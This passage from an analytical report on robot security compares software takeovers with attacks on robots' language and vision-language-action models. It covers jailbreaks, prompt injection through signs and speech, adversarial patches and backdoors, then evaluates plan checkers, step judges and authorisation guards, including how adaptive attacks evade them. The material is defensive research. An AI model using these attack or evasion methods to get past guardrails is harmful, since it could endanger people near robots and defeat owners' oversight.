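$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),$$

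where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be sensible during cleaning but dangerous if someone is sitting below it. Checking $a_t$ without $s_t$ would miss the difference.

Their other two reasons are that small errors compound over time, often because the perception software does not pass the planner any measure of its uncertainty, and that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. An attacker with an ordinary user account could exploit the second by asking a robot to move a chair into a dark hallway and, an hour later, asking someone to meet the robot at the other end. A filter that checked each request separately would probably allow both.

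Most of Ma and colleagues' examples need no attacker, so they are more useful for explaining how a small error becomes a serious accident than how an intruder gets in. The attack on the G1's agent fits a broader version of their argument, because the danger came from the privileges the software gave to the model's output. A team that tested only the model or only the software could have missed the danger.

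The three views partly answer different questions. Huang and colleagues identify the easiest way into one current robot, research on VLAs identifies the weaknesses that would remain after that robot was patched, and Ma and colleagues explain why either route could lead to serious harm. The three views differ mainly on what to fix first, which depends on whether an attacker who can already take over the computer has any reason to mislead the model.

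### Does a takeover make model attacks redundant?

The case for redundancy can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker who controls the robot's main computer can send the motors any command that the policy could send.
2. Taking over the computer is no harder than misleading the model.
3. Attackers use the easiest route that achieves their aim.
4. Misleading the model therefore adds little to the risk.

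The premise about motor commands is true of many current robots, but it would fail if a separate device accepted movement commands only from the policy and the intruder could change neither the device nor the policy. An intruder may still want to use the policy's skills, but someone with full control of the computer can usually give the policy new instructions without misleading it.

The premise about difficulty depends much more on the attacker. Suppose an attacker has a probability $p_S$ of taking over the computer and $p_M$ of achieving the same aim through the model. If the two attempts are independent and the attacker can make both, the model route adds

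$$p_M(1-p_S)$$

to the probability of success. Some invented values show how much this can vary:

| Attacker | $p_S$ | $p_M$ | Added by the model route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network of an unpatched robot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The same person after the robot is patched | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A visitor who can only show the robot a sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The model is equally easy to mislead in every row. Patching the software makes the network attacker much less likely to succeed overall, but it makes attacking through the model nine times as important to that attacker.

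The clearest counterexample to the redundancy argument is a visitor who can use only speech, signs and interference with the sensors. There may be fewer such visitors than expected, because a visitor with a phone is also within Bluetooth range and belongs nearer the top row while a flaw like UniPwn remains open. Fixing Bluetooth would leave that visitor with only the first three methods.

Some attackers also want the harm to look like an accident, and that changes which route is easiest. If a sign makes a robot hit someone, the logs may show an ordinary decision by the policy, and the attacker can remove the sign afterwards. But the robot's camera has to see the sign, so any video the owner keeps may show it clearly. An intruder on the computer could also disguise the attack by feeding the policy false readings or deleting logs, but the break-in might leave other traces.

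The argument fails in a different way when the attacker takes over the computer by misleading the model, as on the G1. Misleading the model is not redundant there, because the takeover depends on it.

Some intruders can use the owner's app but cannot change the robot's software, which gives them more access than a visitor but less than root. The Ecovacs intruders seem to have had this kind of access. On a robot whose app passes instructions to a language model, the model's refusal could be the last check before the robot moves. The redundancy argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who does not already control the computer.

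### What attackers choose to do

Research outside robotics suggests that attackers would use simpler methods than many laboratory studies do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues questioned the focus on barely visible changes to images. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. A visitor who wants a robot arm to fail could also cover its camera or put a box in its way, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the policy.

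Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared research with practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Gradients are the calculations behind many adversarial patches. The team examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial machine-learning detector and found that the pages' creators relied on simple tricks, such as altering company logos. These attackers targeted a model because it stood between them and their victims, but they didn't need advanced mathematics to get past it.

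For a robot, the nearest equivalent is a spoken request or a printed sentence. This suggests that prompt injection and jailbreaks deserve more weight in a threat model than optimised patches. The comparison is limited because a phisher can test thousands of pages with little effort, while a stranger in a hospital corridor gets only a few attempts before someone notices. However, an attacker who buys the same robot can practise in private.

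The finding also supports putting the software layer first. If an attacker can reach the login, a default password is easier to use than an adversarial patch or a carefully worded sign. Where both routes are open, most attackers who want control of a robot will probably try the password first.

### Gaps and biases in the evidence

Few robots with learned policies are in service, so attacks on those policies would be rare in the record even if they were easy. Suppose that each machine faces the same chance of a software attack, that 2% of machines (an invented figure) also have a learned policy, and that a policy is as likely to be attacked as the software. There would then be two model incidents for every 100 software incidents. Among the six incidents in the table, the expected number of model incidents would be about 0.1, so finding none is no surprise. Any other small share would lead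 to the same conclusion.

Model attacks also leave less evidence. A network intrusion may leave a login record, an unfamiliar program or a strange connection, but a spoken instruction leaves nothing unless the robot records sound. Software attacks can go unnoticed too, but investigators at the smaller Polish heat plant had router logs. The record of incidents therefore probably misses a larger share of attacks on models than of attacks on software.

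Researchers mostly test what they can buy or download. Unitree robots dominate the work on takeovers, and open models such as OpenVLA are common targets in the work on adversarial patches and backdoors. Much less is public about expensive humanoids in factories or the policies that their makers keep secret. This bias affects both layers, so correcting for it could make either one look riskier relative to the other.

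Some reports of attacks are too vague to use. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM says there have been "several reported cyberattacks on cobots", the collaborative arms that work beside people. Nobody can assign these attacks to a layer without knowing how the attackers got in or what the arms did.

These biases mean that the model layer's share of the risk is probably larger than it appears in the record, by an unknown amount. The ranking still holds for current consumer robots because it also rests on direct tests of what an intruder could do. If a robot gives root access to anyone within Bluetooth range, an attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in its policy. The ranking could easily reverse for a well-patched robot in a public lobby, where hundreds of strangers can speak to it but not log in.

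### How AI changes the balance

AI is making software flaws easier to find. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI found let an attacker run code remotely. IOActive argues that robots used to be partly protected because few people understood how they were built, and that AI has removed that protection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers have gained more from AI than defenders have.

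Defenders can use the same tools. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic showed that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in software without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The models also found new flaws, including one in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip, and more than a hundred in a component of the Linux kernel. The Caliptra flaw now has a fix, and Linux maintainers are working on fixes for the kernel flaws. Many robots, including the Go2, run Linux, so their makers may benefit from this work if they pass the updates on.

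Makers fix flaws more slowly than researchers find them. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports that one flaw in widely used controller software affected 26 products, with fixes available for 13. Roughly half of recorded robot flaws also have a confirmed fix. If researchers find 100 flaws a month and makers fix half, 50 remain open. If researchers find twice as many and makers still fix half, 100 remain open. Makers would have to fix 75% to keep the number at 50.

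Attackers can also study the published details of a flaw before owners install the fix. Finding flaws faster is therefore likely to increase the risk from the software layer in the short term, especially for robots whose makers respond slowly or have stopped supporting them.

For well-supported robots, AI could eventually leave the model with a larger share of the remaining risk. If AI helps makers find flaws before release and write fixes that install automatically, attackers will have fewer easy ways into the computer. AI also makes the model easier to attack. In 2024, for example, RoboPAIR used language models to automate the search for jailbreaks. A maker can block a known jailbreak, but an attacker can use AI to look for a rewording that gets past the block.

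## When defences at the model change the outcome

A defence at the model is most useful when the attacker can only speak to the robot or alter the scene, when the software layer is already hard to break into, when the model can call powerful functions, or when the robot could do harm at its normal speed and force, for example by cutting the wrong thing. It does almost nothing against an attacker who can send commands to the motors without going through the model.

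The invented attack tree from earlier roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose a checker cuts the probability that an attack on the language planner succeeds from 0.1 to 0.0025. An intruder takes over the robot's computer with probability 0.3 if the software is unpatched and 0.01 if it is well secured. An independent safety controller stops nine in ten harmful movements, unless it cannot recognise the kind of harm.

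| Software | Safety controller | Probability of harm without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | Recognises the harm | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Well secured | Recognises the harm | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Unpatched | Cannot recognise the harm | 0.383 | 0.316 |
| Well secured | Cannot recognise the harm | 0.127 | 0.032 |

The checker removes about 17% of the risk on the unpatched robot and 75% on the secured one. Its absolute effect is ten times larger when the safety controller cannot detect the harm than when it can.

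### Checking a plan against rules

The factor of 40 is roughly what the plan checker RoboGuard achieved in simulation (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). A designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and lists the functions the robot can perform. While the robot runs, a second language model reads the robot's map of nearby places and objects and turns the rules into specific constraints, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model does not receive the user's instruction, so a jailbreak in the instruction cannot reach it directly.

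The second model writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always", "never" and "until". An ordinary program then checks the plan against the constraints, action by action, and replaces any plan that breaks one. The constraints change with the map. In one trial, a jailbroken planner planned to find and hit a person. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, then blocked the approach once the robot had detected someone.

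Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program always enforces the constraints it receives. The proof does not show that those constraints are the right ones, and RoboGuard failed when they were not. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in one group of simulations rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

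A separate team has since tested RoboGuard again. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, compared it with their own checker, RuleGraph, using symbolic simulations with no physical robot:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original study, no checker, automated jailbreak | 92.3% |
| Original study, RoboGuard, same jailbreak | 2.3% |
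| Original study, attacker adapts after seeing RoboGuard's decisions | 2.5% |
| Original study, attacker also sees its constraints and map | 5.2% |
| Later study, RoboGuard, automated jailbreak | 5.7% |
| Later study, attacker adapts after seeing its constraints and map | 10.0% |
| Later study, instructions that mostly mix safe and harmful tasks | 9.3% |

Even the 10% figure is a large improvement on an unprotected planner. RoboGuard had a different weakness with mixed instructions, handling only 16.5% of them correctly. In most of the remaining cases, it refused the whole instruction or approved a harmless plan that was incomplete or wrong. One harmful instruction would have left an oven on with its door open. The plan passed because RoboGuard's second model wrote a constraint against switching the oven off instead of on.

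RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and checks the remaining plan against each relevant rule. It let no attacks through, handled 83.5% of the mixed instructions correctly and completed all 40 purely safe ones. However, its developers had an interest in beating the older method, and no successes in 70 adaptive attacks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 4%.

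On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbreaks, every one of which had worked without it. The robot also completed ten safe tasks without a false alarm, but with so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. An owner would need a much longer trial before relying on RoboGuard every day.

Ravichandran and colleagues measure how much computation RoboGuard uses, but not how many seconds of delay it adds. Each check used one query and about 4,300 tokens, the units of text a language model processes, while preparing an adaptive attack took 15 queries and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. They suggest that this puts an extra burden on attackers. However, the comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and reuse it, while the robot has to run a new check each time.

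RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It is well suited to defending against an attacker who can only give instructions, but an attacker who hides a person from the robot's sensors could prevent RoboGuard from writing the relevant constraint.

### Judging a plan step by step

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the MuTRAP backdoor, uses a language model to judge each action in turn. It does not need a designer to write rules. The system removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and records what has changed. If a plan pours bleach into a cup and several steps later serves coffee in it, the record should help the judge connect the two. Because PROTEA examines the plan rather than the instruction, it could also catch a backdoored planner, provided that the judge is a different, trusted model.

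The researchers built a test set by inserting harmful behaviour into household plans. They measured recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of flagged plans that really were harmful. For three models, judging step by step was worse than simply showing the judge the whole plan:

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
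|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With Grok-3-mini, these figures imply nearly six times as many false alarms. The judges treated walking towards a bin as suspicious and throwing away clean towels as malicious. PROTEA did help three other models, whose recall on whole plans was only 51% to 79%. The loss of valuables such as keys and phones was the hardest harm for all the models to detect, probably because throwing something away is usually harmless.

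False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in the test set, because harmful plans should be much rarer there. If a share $\pi$ of plans is harmful and the judge flags a fraction $r$ of harmful plans and $f$ of harmless ones, its precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 95% of harmful plans but also flags 5% of harmless ones, about 49 out of 50 alarms are false (a precision of about 2%). An owner who had to approve each interrupted task would soon be tempted to switch the judge off.

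Altaweel and colleagues do not report how much delay PROTEA adds. It calls a language model twice for each action that passes, once to judge the action and once to update the record, so a plan with 30 actions needs about 60 calls. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the judge. In their demonstration on a real arm, the robot threw away a medicine container, which shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but not that PROTEA would have stopped it.

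### Protecting a policy that writes no plan

RoboGuard and PROTEA both need a plan they can read, and a VLA may never produce one. One alternative is to train the policy to cope with disturbances. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, first trained policies on increasingly distorted instructions and images, then on clean examples to restore their ordinary skill. They tested the result on a real arm with two tasks, putting a cube on a plate and a carrot in a bowl. Combining their results by type of disturbance gives these successes:

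| Condition | Cube, original policy | Cube, retrained | Carrot, original policy | Carrot, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Extra text around the instruction | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Distorted images | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Retraining made the carrot task immune to the added text but barely helped with the cube. The fall from eight to six on the undisturbed cube task could easily be chance. In simulation, the OpenVLA policy's average success hardly changed on kinds of image distortion that were not in its training (68.6% before and after). The disturbances were also fixed in advance, so these results give little evidence of how a retrained policy would perform against an attacker who designs a patch for it. A practical advantage of retraining is that it adds no separate check while the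 robot is moving.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and checks what it sees. Joint sensors and the known shape of the arm show where the arm should appear in the camera image. The defence compares this with where the policy's visual features place it. If region $k$ of the image holds a share $w_k$ of the evidence for the arm and lies at distance $d_k$ from the arm's expected position, the mismatch is

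$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k d_k^2}.$$

For example, if a patch draws 20% of the evidence to a point 100 pixels away, $D$ is about 45 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a set limit, the defence masks the regions that contribute most to the mismatch.

On a real arm, the policy completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and raised the number completed to 16. In simulation, the researchers also designed patches to avoid detection. As these patches became harder to detect, they disrupted the robot less, until they were no more disruptive than random noise. The defence changed the success rate on undisturbed tasks by at most three percentage points, so false alarms did little damage there. The researchers call the method lightweight but do not report how many seconds of delay it adds.

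The defence cannot catch a patch that misrepresents only the target object, because the arm would still appear where it should. It also assumes the joint readings are genuine, so an intruder who can falsify them, as Stuxnet falsified pressure readings, could defeat the check. RoboGuard's map and PROTEA's record of the room would be equally vulnerable to tampering, so all three defences depend on the software layer being secure.

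### What a speed or force limit cannot see

Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that limits the force, pressure and energy of contact with a person. A controller that measures only force cannot identify what is in the gripper. A push of 20 newtons exerts a pressure of 0.2 megapascals when spread over a square centimetre of skin, but 20 megapascals through a blade edge with an area of one square millimetre. A pressure limit would help only if the controller had data showing that the robot was holding a blade.

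Some harm involves no dangerous contact. A robot can deliver the wrong medicine, record someone in private or pour detergent into a coffee maker while moving gently and touching nobody. A camera that tracks people would not prevent this, since nobody needs to be nearby. Preventing such harm requires a defence that accounts for what the task means or what the owner has authorised.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested authorisation separately from physical safety. In its design, the owner approves a signed mission listing the permitted actions, objects, places and times, and a program outside the language model compares every proposed action with that list. If a sign told a delivery robot to go to a different room, the robot could get there without a collision, but the program would reject the journey because only the owner can change the destination.

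The AuthGuard-R evaluation first used 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. A check for physical safety alone passed all 11, while a combined check of safety and authorisation rejected them all and allowed seven legitimate actions. The evaluation then used 240 trials of attacks meant to mislead two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R blocked all 109 of these actions, including those from attacks that adapted to the model's earlier answers, but the attacks did not adapt to AuthGuard-R itself.

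The tests used no robot or robot simulator, and they included only seven legitimate actions, far too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. The study gives formulas for the added delay but no measurements. According to the study, rare long pauses can matter more than a small average delay, because the robot may be moving when a pause occurs.

An early version also let the robot return to base when it should not have, because the researchers had forgotten to require a low battery and the program enforced the mission as written. Permission limits therefore shift the difficulty from the model to whoever writes the permissions, and an owner who wants a general household helper may struggle to list everything it should be allowed to do.

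### Measures outside the model

Feng and colleagues trace three attack chains that begin in different parts of a robot. They assign protective measures to layers, not to these chains, but the match is mostly clear from where each chain starts:

| Chain | What a defence at the model can do | Main measures outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A false signal makes a sensor report an obstacle, and the robot brakes suddenly | Little, if it relies on the same sensor | Backup sensors, preferably of a different type |
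| An intruder's program joins the middleware and sends the motors a false speed | Nothing | Authenticated middleware; a safety controller that limits speed |
| Poisoned training data or a malicious update plants a backdoor, which a scene later triggers | Possibly catch the harmful plan or action | Checks on where data came from; secure updates |

Feng and colleagues stress that the three chains are examples and do not cover every way an attack can spread.

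Five measures outside the model would have stopped or limited many of the attacks on public record:

| Measure | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits on the model's functions | The spoken sentence that took over a G1's computer | Harmful use of permitted functions |
| Authenticated middleware | False sensor readings or motor commands from an unauthorised program | An intruder inside an authorised program |
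| Signed firmware | The forged Unitree update | Flaws in genuine firmware; a stolen signing key |
| Per-device credentials | UniPwn's shared Bluetooth keys | A server that gives one device too much access, as Shark's did |
| Safety controller out of the network's reach | Excessive speed or force, whichever layer the command came from | Harm within its limits |

Of the five defences, only the safety controller works whichever layer the attacker enters, because it acts on the robot's movement itself. The Triton intruders reprogrammed safety controllers remotely, so keeping this one out of the network's reach has to mean that nobody can do the same to it.

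Authenticated middleware also protects the maps and joint readings that defences at the model rely on, so a maker should usually turn it on before adding a plan checker. Permission limits are worth setting early too, because removing functions that the model never needs causes no false alarms.

For most robots, a plan checker or a more robust policy comes after the five outside measures. It deserves a higher priority if strangers can speak to the robot, or if the robot handles knives, medicines or hot liquids, because much of the risk in these cases remains even with those measures in place.

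### What the rules require

Current standards and laws deal with the software layer and the safety controller in much more detail than with the learned policy:

| Rule | In force | Main requirements | Coverage of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Safety functions for industrial robots and their work areas; cybersecurity where it affects safety | No specific test |
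| IEC 62443 | A series published in parts; voluntary on the same terms | Secure development, access control and software integrity for industrial control systems | No specific test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Protection of safety-related software and connections against corruption | Partial |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates | As part of the product's software, with no specific test |

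ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it doesn't apply to a household humanoid. IEC 62443 would help a factory keep intruders away from its robots, but a robot could meet its requirements and still follow instructions on a stranger's sign.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering the learned policy. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. This could cover a misleading sign, but the regulation includes no test for one. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space. If a machine-learning system of this kind performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it.

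It is less clear how these provisions apply to a policy whose weights stay fixed after sale. They may also give makers a reason to keep safety functions in a conventional controller, because a learned system that stops the robot near people could face a stricter assessment.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. This duty already applies to connected robots sold in the EU, including older models. The act defines vulnerability broadly enough that it might include a planner's tendency to obey signs, but manufacturers and regulators have not yet settled what would count as fixing it.

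Feng and colleagues call the safety of a robot's own decisions the newest and least codified part of the field. They list ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI and functional safety, among the main references. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.
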